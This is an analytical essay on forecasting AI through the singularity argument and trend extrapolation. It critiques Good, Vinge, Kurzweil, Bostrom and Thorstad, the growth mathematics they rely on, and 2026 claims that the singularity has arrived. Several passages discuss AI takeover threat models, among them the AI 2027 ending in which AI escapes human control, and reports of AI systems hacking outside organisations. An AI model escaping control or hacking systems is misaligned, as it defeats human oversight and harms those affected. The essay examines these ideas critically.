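# The Singularity Argument and Trend Extrapolation as Bases for Forecasting AI

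## The singularity argument and trend forecasting in outline

People who forecast when AI will become very capable, and how fast, mostly reason in one of two ways. The singularity argument is that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one again, until machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for anyone to predict. That supposed point is the singularity. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to measurements of how some quantity has grown, such as the computation used to train AI systems or scores on a test, and extends the curve with a stated range of error.

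The singularity argument and trend forecasting overlap, though people often treat them as opposites. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity, argued for it from graphs of computer performance. Some of the models that forecasters now build on trend data include a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which is the mechanism of the singularity argument. Asking what a forecast is based on is usually more useful than asking which approach it belongs to.

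### Where the idea came from

An early use of the word "singularity" comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology and ways of life changing ever faster, as if approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and mentions neither thinking machines nor a date. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on Kurzweil and his forerunners.

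In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now usually means a runaway rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, though some economists reserve it for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Recursive self-improvement is a looser term for any process in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then contributes more. Writers disagree about whether the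 term applies while people are still involved in the work.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts that in a 1962 essay he had already guessed it would be built in 1978 and cost $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010) that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge's NASA symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), spread the term. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, and thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Its arrival would be a point "where our models must be discarded". Largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady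 curve for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Kurzweil (2001) made trend extrapolation the main argument for the singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plots speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He attributed the acceleration to feedback, in which each generation of tools helps to build the next, and extended the pattern to technology in general and back through biological evolution.

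Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005. On the book's website, he estimates that matching a human brain takes about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and predicts that this much hardware would cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expects reverse-engineering the brain to supply the software by the end of the 2020s. Machines would then redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, leading to the singularity in 2045.

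### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, complained in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mixing them together into "Singularity paste". He sorted the meanings into schools and stated a modest and a strong claim for each.

Kurzweil's school of thought about the singularity is called accelerating change. Its modest claim is that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so people who expect change to continue at the pace they have experienced will underestimate it. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

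Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school the "event horizon" school, after the boundary of a black hole, past which nobody outside can see. The school argues that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future will become different in kind once technology improves on them. The strong form of the argument says the future will be absolutely unpredictable to anyone less intelligent than the new minds.

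The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence surges far past human level before it reaches physical limits.

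Although the modest claims support one another, the strong ones conflict. Anyone who extends today's rate of chip improvement to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that such a future is predictable and that no intelligence explosion will occur, since an explosion would push progress above the extrapolated curve. Chalmers instead sorts uses of "singularity" by strictness. In his loose sense, ever faster change leads to unpredictable consequences; in his strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He settles on a middle sense, Good's recursive mechanism with or without the infinity, and most later argument concerns this version.

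The claim that events after the singularity are unpredictable is an odd basis for a forecast. In its strongest form, it means that nobody can say whether greater-than-human minds will keep improving themselves, or whether progress will speed up or stall once they arrive. Yet Vinge predicts that progress will be "much more rapid" when such minds drive it, and he makes this prediction with the sort of model he wants people to discard. The claim still allows a forecast of when these minds will arrive, but the date needs separate support, which Vinge took from the hardware trend.

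A weaker version of the singularity argument survives, in which the details of the future are unpredictable but its outline is not. Yudkowsky points out that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. But a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still bet sensibly on who will win. Kurzweil takes roughly this view, and holds that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity despite the limits of their brains. This seems right, but it gives up the more dramatic claim that the future beyond the singularity is unpredictable. If the outline is predictable, someone has to supply the model that predicts it.

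### Extending a trend

The standard example of a technology trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and ten years later he revised the figure to every two years. A forecaster who extends the two-year rate over a decade gets five doublings, or 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times as many transistors on a chip.

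The economist John Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a reprint of his 2005 review of Kurzweil, gives the doubling time as eighteen months to two years. Over a decade, doubling every eighteen months gives a multiple of about 100, while doubling every two years gives 32. Over twenty years, the multiples are roughly 10,000 and 1,000. Because a small difference in doubling time changes the result this much, an extrapolation without a range of error is hard to take seriously.

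Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that its percentage rate, and therefore its doubling time, is constant. With a starting value N₀ and a doubling time T, the value after t years is N₀ × 2<sup>t/T</sup>. On a graph whose vertical axis rises in equal multiples (1, 10, 100), the curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to fit and tempting to extend.

An exponential never reaches infinity, and no point on it is special. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that from anywhere on the curve, things look impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Kurzweil grants that the growth rates stay finite, but he describes the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. This is a problem because where an exponential looks vertical depends on the scale of the graph.

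In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later disowned. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves AIs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, and the speed after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the starting speed.

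| Years elapsed | Doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |

Both columns are cases of a general form in which the quantity N grows at a rate kN<sup>1+b</sup>, where k is a constant. Growth is exponential when b is zero and hyperbolic for any positive b, including the example above, where b = 1. When b is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as N grows. An argument about whether self-improvement runs away can therefore often be restated as an argument about the value of b, which is much easier to address with evidence.

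Chalmers points out that nothing physical goes to infinity, and he argues only that speed and intelligence might reach whatever limits physics allows. A hyperbolic model must therefore stop being true by the date at which it goes to infinity, so that date doesn't mark an event.

The two kinds of growth are also hard to tell apart on little data. Kurzweil writes that the world will make twenty years of progress (at the rate of the year 2000) in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. *Appendix L*, a critique of his book, treats these steps as successive doublings and extends them to an absurd conclusion. Intervals that keep halving, from fourteen years to seven to three and a half and so on, would indeed add up to only twenty-eight years, ending in 2028. But Kurzweil also states that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. Under that rule,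 successive twenty-year amounts of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two intervals are close to those in the halving series, but the later ones shrink more slowly, and their total grows without limit.

Forecasters apply this arithmetic to the inputs of AI systems as well as their outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method matches last year's performance with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Growth in algorithmic efficiency is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a hypothetical case where training compute doubles twice a year and efficiency doubles once, effective compute doubles every four months and grows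 eightfold a year.

Chalmers distrusted forecasts from hardware because he thought software was the biggest bottleneck (the input whose scarcity holds back progress however plentiful the others become). Effective compute partly addresses this objection because it also counts software progress, or at least the part that reduces the number of operations needed. But it is still an input, and predicting what a system can do from it requires a further measured relationship, which may fail even if the trend in effective compute continues.

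Algorithmic efficiency is also the easiest place to include self-improvement in a trend model, because AI systems that find better algorithms raise it without more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this software loop from loops in which AI improves chip technology or chip production, and predicts that the software loop will come first because it has the shortest time lags. The acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, which requires much more than AI being useful to its developers.

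### What makes a forecast sound

A forecast of either kind deserves more weight if it concerns a measurable quantity, is based on data, gives a date and a range, includes a mechanism, and is part of a record that someone can score, though few forecasts meet all five criteria.

A forecast most needs a measurable quantity, because without one people cannot agree on whether the predicted event has happened. In 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman suggested that AI may already have reached the singularity, according to Live Science, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called the idea laughable. They are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because there is no measure of the singularity. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is less exact than it looks. He ties it to machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, but AI Impacts objects in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that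 it is unclear why a particular event should happen at that multiple, or why the changes he expects in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption.

Kurzweil's data on 49 machines are reasonable evidence about the price of calculation but much weaker evidence about technology in general. Quiggin observed in 2005 that change outside computing and the internet had become very slow; Americans, for example, were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. For the broader claim, Kurzweil relies on a chart of milestones from the first cells to the computer. *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that the chart shows only a countdown to the present, drawn on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil replies that fifteen separate lists of milestones give the same pattern, but their agreement adds little support if every list records the recent past in finer detail than the remote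 past.

Vinge handles dates better than Kurzweil because he gave a window rather than a single year, as Kurzweil did. Good gave a deadline and a probability, though only "more probable than not", and his forecast can also be checked.

Forecasters need a mechanism because no exponential trend continues indefinitely, as Quiggin says, and they cannot know what would stop a curve if they do not know why it rises. Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law would end, by 2019 at the latest, but he expected another technology to take over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He compared the smooth overall trend to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. The analogy makes his forecast look stronger than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of enormous numbers of molecules, and nobody has derived Kurzweil's curve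 from the behaviour of inventors. The handful of past handovers from one technology to the next gives the forecast some support but does not establish a law. Good's argument, by contrast, is nearly all mechanism, and it does not by itself establish how fast the explosion would go. Vinge named a sign that would suggest his forecast was failing. He wrote that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware curves might start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

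Trend forecasters can build a track record more easily than people who predict a singularity. Someone who projects transistor counts two years ahead can check the result in two years and then make another projection, whereas a singularity would happen only once. But a good track record covers only the conditions in which the forecasts were tested. Human researchers did most of the work behind every curve that Vinge and Kurzweil extended, so the curves' past reliability is weak evidence about what would happen to them if machines took over the research.

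## Whether the singularity comes from fiction, and whether that counts against it

Vinge was a novelist as well as an academic, and critics have long used this to dismiss the singularity as science fiction. They are claiming both that the idea started in stories and that nothing better than stories supports it.

### Which parts appeared first in fiction

The idea of a self-improving machine appeared first in fiction. In John W. Campbell's magazine story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design better machines over several generations. After describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, Good called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 but left out the remark about science fiction.

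Mathematicians also reached the idea by argument, well before Vinge wrote about it. Muehlhauser (2012) traces a line of non-fiction back to 1951, when Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another passage from that year, in which Turing considered switching off the power at strategic moments and thought people would feel "greatly humbled" even if that worked. By 1959 Good had added the recursive step, in which people use a good enough machine to design a better one and an "explosion" follows.

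Good (1962) described how this might happen. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much on one with a baby's, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good traced his 1965 paper to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

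The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson is therefore wrong to write, in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, that the singularity "began as" Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981). The novella doesn't seem to use Good's mechanism either. According to Erik Sofge's plot summary in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, a 2014 attack on the singularity, the AI is an abandoned government security program that slowly grew as the networks around it became more powerful, and nobody, human or machine, set out to design it as a mind.

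Ideas also moved from research into fiction. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and an obituary in MacTutor's *Irving John "Jack" Good* suggests that the 1965 papers made Good the obvious choice. In his book of the same name, Arthur C. Clarke used the names of Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain how the computer HAL 9000 could think, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Worries about superintelligence that come from HAL therefore come partly from Good. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem wrote about machine intelligence in his long essay *Summa Technologiae* and again in the fictional *Golem XIV*, according to nworbmot's blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*.

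People were connecting AI with fiction before Good's paper appeared. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) linked fears of the computer to Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines.

Vinge's 1993 paper draws on both fiction and technical work. His predicted date depends mainly on the hardware trend and his recursive step matches Good's, so neither depends on fiction. But when Vinge raises the possibility that the major changes could take only hours, his only reference is *Blood Music*, a story by Greg Bear. His claim that the future will be unpredictable also draws partly on his work as a novelist. He reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their experience is some evidence about how hard it is to write a convincing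 character who is cleverer than the author, but much weaker evidence about what forecasters can know.

### Faith in place of evidence

In his Popular Science essay, Sofge calls belief in the singularity "a secular, SF-based belief system". He bases this partly on the idea's origin in fiction, but his better point is that science-fiction writers tend to skip over how the machine becomes intelligent. *True Names* explains its AI in a few paragraphs at the end. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer exchange data that the audience never sees and merge within minutes into a single all-knowing entity. In *The Terminator*, the military system Skynet simply "got smart". Sofge accuses believers of skipping the same step by assuming that processing power will produce intelligence, as AI pioneers did when they set deadlines for human-level AI that then passed.

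This criticism applies to anyone who thinks that fast enough hardware alone will produce a mind. It is less fair to Vinge, who expected creating the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. It mostly doesn't apply to Good's argument, in which the explosion starts only after somebody has built a machine that is good at designing machines, but that condition leaves a forecaster unable to tell when the explosion will start.

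In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues more broadly that the idea of a superhuman AI takeover is "more akin to a religious belief". He says there was no evidence for any of the five assumptions behind the fear of it: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that people will make it general-purpose, that silicon can hold human intelligence, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most human problems.

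His list overstates what Good's argument needs. An intelligence explosion could stop at some limit and still leave people far behind, and it could happen without quickly curing cancer. The assumption of exponential progress matters more to a forecaster, and Kelly investigated it by asking AI experts for evidence. They told him there was no metric for intelligence. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion, since exponentially growing effort produced only steady gains. This objection is serious, but measurements can address it. Researchers have since built measures of AI capability that did not exist in 2017, so the argument is now largely about what those measures mean.

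The roboticist Rodney Brooks also compares the singularity to religion, but he mainly objects that its supporters make claims nobody could refute. Brooks (2017) imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he could not guess its limits. He might suppose it would run forever without recharging or turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people treat future AI the same way. When he doubts a claim about it, they offer no argument and just tell him he does not understand how powerful it will be.

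Brooks also offered evidence that is now out of date. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. By 2026 even the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is sceptical about the singularity, was telling Live Science that AI systems were very good at coding and mathematical proofs. Brooks's warning about magic is still sound, though. Anyone who claims that a future machine will do something should be able to say what would stop it from doing so.

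### What an idea's origin can settle

Sofge's article annoyed the futurist George Dvorsky enough that he arranged a debate with Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist whom Sofge had quoted as a sceptic. In the debate, published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky defends the singularity by arguing that speculative fiction has predictive power and that technology could escape human comprehension and control.

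The argument that fiction predicts the future well is weak unless someone also counts its failed predictions. Robinson did roughly this for a 1964 newspaper article by Isaac Asimov about life in 2014. Robinson judged that a bit more than half of its roughly 50 predictions were right, though some now look obvious. That is respectable, but the article was not fiction, and Asimov was unusually good at prediction. Robinson himself thinks science-fiction writers guess and are honest about guessing.

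Dvorsky also argues, without relying on fiction, that a growing population of specialised AI systems, some of them improving themselves or designing successors, could surpass people across many fields without being conscious or thinking like humans. Naam agrees that smarter-than-human AI is possible in principle but thinks it is much harder and further away than enthusiasts believe, because many problems in computing need exponentially more processing power for each steady gain. Dvorsky declines to argue about timelines, so his defence shows at most that AI could surpass people in this way. Both favour dropping the word "singularity", which Naam dislikes because it suggests division by zero and has acquired a quasi-religious aura.

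Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. If writing science fiction disqualified Vinge's opinion on the singularity, it would also disqualify the scepticism of Naam, whose novels feature uploaded minds, and Robinson, who writes science fiction for a living. Brooks recalls that Clarke published a paper in 1945 on using geostationary satellites to provide worldwide radio coverage. Engineers could check that proposal without considering his science fiction.

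A belief's origin matters when it is the belief's only support. If someone expects a computer network to suddenly wake up only because it happened in a film, pointing out that the film is fiction removes that reason but doesn't show that the belief is false. Similarly, Bear's story isn't a good argument for Vinge's suggestion that the world could change within hours, though someone might find one.

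Yudkowsky defends the intelligence explosion but rejects its most famous fictional illustrations as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that people who hear about advanced AI immediately think of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and then reason as if those films were records of real events. A writer chose what happens in a film, so its events are not a sample of anything. He also argues that even a careful author cannot write a story as a forecast, because a forecast spreads probability over many outcomes and a story has to pick one. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is titanium with 30% probability and an ordinary crowbar with 20%.

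His warning applies equally to dismissals. Someone who says AI cannot become dangerous because that is the plot of *The Terminator* is also using the film as evidence.

### When a story does the work of a forecast

Marcus makes a different objection to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that narrates the next few years of AI development as a series of dated events. In its darker ending, AI systems escape human control and replace humanity. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus argues that *AI 2027* is persuasive because of its narrative technique rather than its forecasting.

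Marcus gives details, some of which the novelist Ewan Morrison helped him find. The scenario introduces five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each more capable than the last, and Marcus says it never explains how anyone could build the later ones. Agent-2 improves daily by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate, but developers only know how to check such data for mathematics, code and a few other subjects. At points where a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story moves to a briefing for the President. Sofge made the same complaint about Skynet, but Marcus is criticizing a work presented as a forecast.

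Marcus thinks better of the scenario's appendix, which contains actual forecasts of when AI will code better than people. All its forecasters allow that this might happen much later than 2027, possibly after 2050, and only one gives it even a 50% chance of happening by 2027. The main story conveys much less of this uncertainty.

Vivid detail can mislead even people who know better. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a bright, outspoken woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. In general,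 P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two events A and B. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Some of the effect may come from how people read the question, and Tversky and Kahneman found that in some problems fewer people make the error when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description. But they also found the error among professionals. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year, and another estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine, but it also ruled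 out every case in which relations were suspended without an invasion.

A scenario about AI works on its readers in the same way. Suppose that a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance that the story is still on course |
|---|---|
| AI agents become reliable | 70% |
| They take over most programming | 49% |
| They take over most AI research | 34% |
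| Progress becomes several times faster | 24% |
| No government slows it down | 17% |

Each step in a story seems likely when the reader comes to it, and makes the next easier to believe. But if there are five steps, and each has a probability of 0.7 given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about one in six.

Marcus does a more extreme version of this calculation. He supposes that *AI 2027* depends on eight independent developments with a 5% chance each, and gets 0.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 4 in 100 billion. He calls the 5% generous and says he is far more likely to be hit by an asteroid. His result is so small mainly because he assumes, for simplicity, that the developments are independent. If AI agents became excellent researchers within a year, many of the later developments would become more likely too. Suppose that the first development has a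 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all eight is then about 0.04%, which is still small but ten million times higher than his figure.

The calculation also gives the chance of only one path to an outcome that may have several. In the five-step example, suppose that if events depart from the story, there is still a 30% chance of reaching the same ending by another route. The ending then has a probability of 17% + (83% × 30%), or about 42%. A detailed story in which AI progress stalls for five specific reasons would look just as improbable as one in which it takes off. So Marcus is right that nobody should treat the plot of *AI 2027* as a likely future, but his arithmetic is of very little help in judging whether an intelligence explosion will happen. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of that outcome across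 all the routes to it. Robinson makes a similar point about science fiction, which he thinks is useful only when people consider the whole range of imagined futures.

### The 2026 claims that it has arrived

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began applying the word "singularity" to the present. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Musk later wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and Altman said the same a few weeks later. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI consciousness as speculative and "made up". Marcus objected that none of the people claiming the singularity had defined the term.

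Vinge did define the singularity, so it is reasonable to test them against his definition. It requires greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress, including the creation of its own successors at ever shorter intervals. Vinge wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

According to Live Science, Musk's evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. Vinge's standard for the singularity requires more than impressive performance at some tasks. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he did not consider that the singularity.

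Test scores can count against Musk's claim but cannot establish it. Live Science pointed to ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar skills. On 24 July the best AI system had scored 30.2% on it, while people generally score close to 100%. The gap could close, but even a perfect score would not show that machines had overtaken people in general.

The hacking incidents fit one of Vinge's predictions, that the event that sets off the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved, but most security failures also surprise the people involved. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the developers had simply failed to isolate their systems properly.

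The requirement that AI drive progress is harder to judge. The Week reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that current systems cannot keep learning. He compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly becoming the main source of improvements to AI, but notes that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. To meet Vinge's definition, Musk and Altman would have to show that each round of improvement is arriving sooner than the last because AI is doing the work, and hacked servers and solved theorems are not evidence of that.

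Bostrom also suggests that people might not notice the singularity when it comes, just as someone falling into a black hole feels nothing special on crossing the event horizon. If so, no evidence available at the time could count against the claim, which is what Brooks objected to. Vinge's account is easier to test. He wrote that a month or two after the event, or even a day or two, "we will be in the Post-Human era". Musk and Altman made their claims in the summer of 2026, and in October people still run the companies, the governments and the AI projects, so by Vinge's definition the singularity has not arrived.

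Hassabis's statement is compatible with that definition, since being in the foothills means the singularity is still ahead, and Vinge's window runs until 2030. But Hassabis didn't say how far ahead it is, so it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. Huang's phrase "made up" fairly describes Skynet and a world transformed within hours, but Good's argument doesn't depend on either, or on AI being conscious. To reject that argument, Huang would have to identify a step in it that fails.

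## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the main objections

Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Because it would itself be the best machine people had designed, it could design something better than itself. Its successor would be an even better designer and could improve on itself in turn.

This reasoning implies that each machine is better than the one before, but it doesn't establish by how much. Whether an explosion follows depends on the size of those improvements, although Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that one would "unquestionably" follow. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability rises a thousandfold in 73 generations. If each gain is instead a tenth smaller than the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), every machine still improves on its maker,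 but capability never reaches 2.7 times its starting level.

| Generations | Capability if every gain is 10% | Capability if each gain is a tenth smaller than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.6 |
| 73 | 1,051 | 2.6 |

### The premise that carries the growth claim

Chalmers (2010) split the argument into three steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, absent defeaters, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation. He set loose time limits of centuries for the first step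 and decades for each of the others.

The step from AI to AI+ needs only a method of making AI that people can go on improving. The step to AI++ needs much more, because the gap in intelligence is huge. For this step, Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, which says that as designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion. The middle column of the table assumes this thesis. If the thesis fails early enough, the right-hand column is a better guide, and there is no explosion even if every other premise is true.

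Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the same issue into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If the AI does the design work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and with constant recalcitrance its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half the effort for the next unit.

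He reaches that supposition by imagining that steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. If the AI's intelligence, I, is 1 when it contributes as much design effort as its human developers, it then grows at a rate of kI(1 + I), where k is (ln 2)/18 per month. From that point, it doubles after seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. This explosive growth comes almost entirely from the assumption about recalcitrance.

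### What supports the premise

The philosopher David Thorstad is the most thorough critic of this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the claim about growth and argues that its defenders have given little evidence for it.

As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that a rate would hold through many generations. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many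 of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without designing computers.

Chalmers pointed out that he could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone. The Turing example then no longer helps, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. But the restated thesis is still better, because researchers who had no such systems to test in 2010 can now give successive AI systems the same research tasks and record how much each contributes.

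Bostrom gave a more detailed argument, with five reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Thorstad thinks three of them describe plausible improvements that would soon run out: tidying up the first computer emulation of a human brain, giving a system more to read, and running it on better hardware. Thorstad says the other two only restate the hope that an explosion will happen: that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might start to improve itself quickly once it reasons well enough across subjects.

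He argues that absorbing the whole Library of Congress would not make a machine superintelligent, because humanity already has those books and has only got so far with them. This dismisses the value of reading too quickly, since no single person has read them all. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Smith (2026), quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who credits recent AI successes in mathematics partly to a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. That ability is an advantage of having all the books in one mind, but it is far from enough reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

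Thorstad's criticism of the 18-month doubling is much stronger. Bostrom said the figure roughly matched Moore's law combined with software advances. But chip makers kept Moore's law going by enormously increasing their research effort, and doubling the transistors on a chip does not make a computer twice as intelligent. Both facts imply that recalcitrance was rising over the period, whereas Bostrom's model needs it to fall. A defender can still reply that chip research is not AI research, and that the recalcitrance of AI software may behave differently. But this reply relies on the recalcitrance of AI software, which still has to be measured, instead of on Bostrom's historical evidence.

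### How much proof the claim needs

Apart from these criticisms, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that such growth will happen, one of which concerns the burden of proof. He thinks the claim that intelligence will undergo sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth is extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence, and showing that the growth is physically possible is not enough. An earlier article in Communications of the ACM similarly argued that arguments for danger from superintelligence rest largely on "mere logical possibility".

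Thorstad uses world population as an example of what goes wrong. It grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model based on hyperbolic growth predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

How extraordinary the claim is depends on the history someone compares it with. One commenter under *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that economic growth has been roughly hyperbolic over the very long run, so continuing that pattern would not be extraordinary. This reply is only partly successful, because the population example was a long-run pattern too. I suspect no baseline will satisfy both sides, but they don't need to agree on one if they can collect enough evidence about AI research itself.

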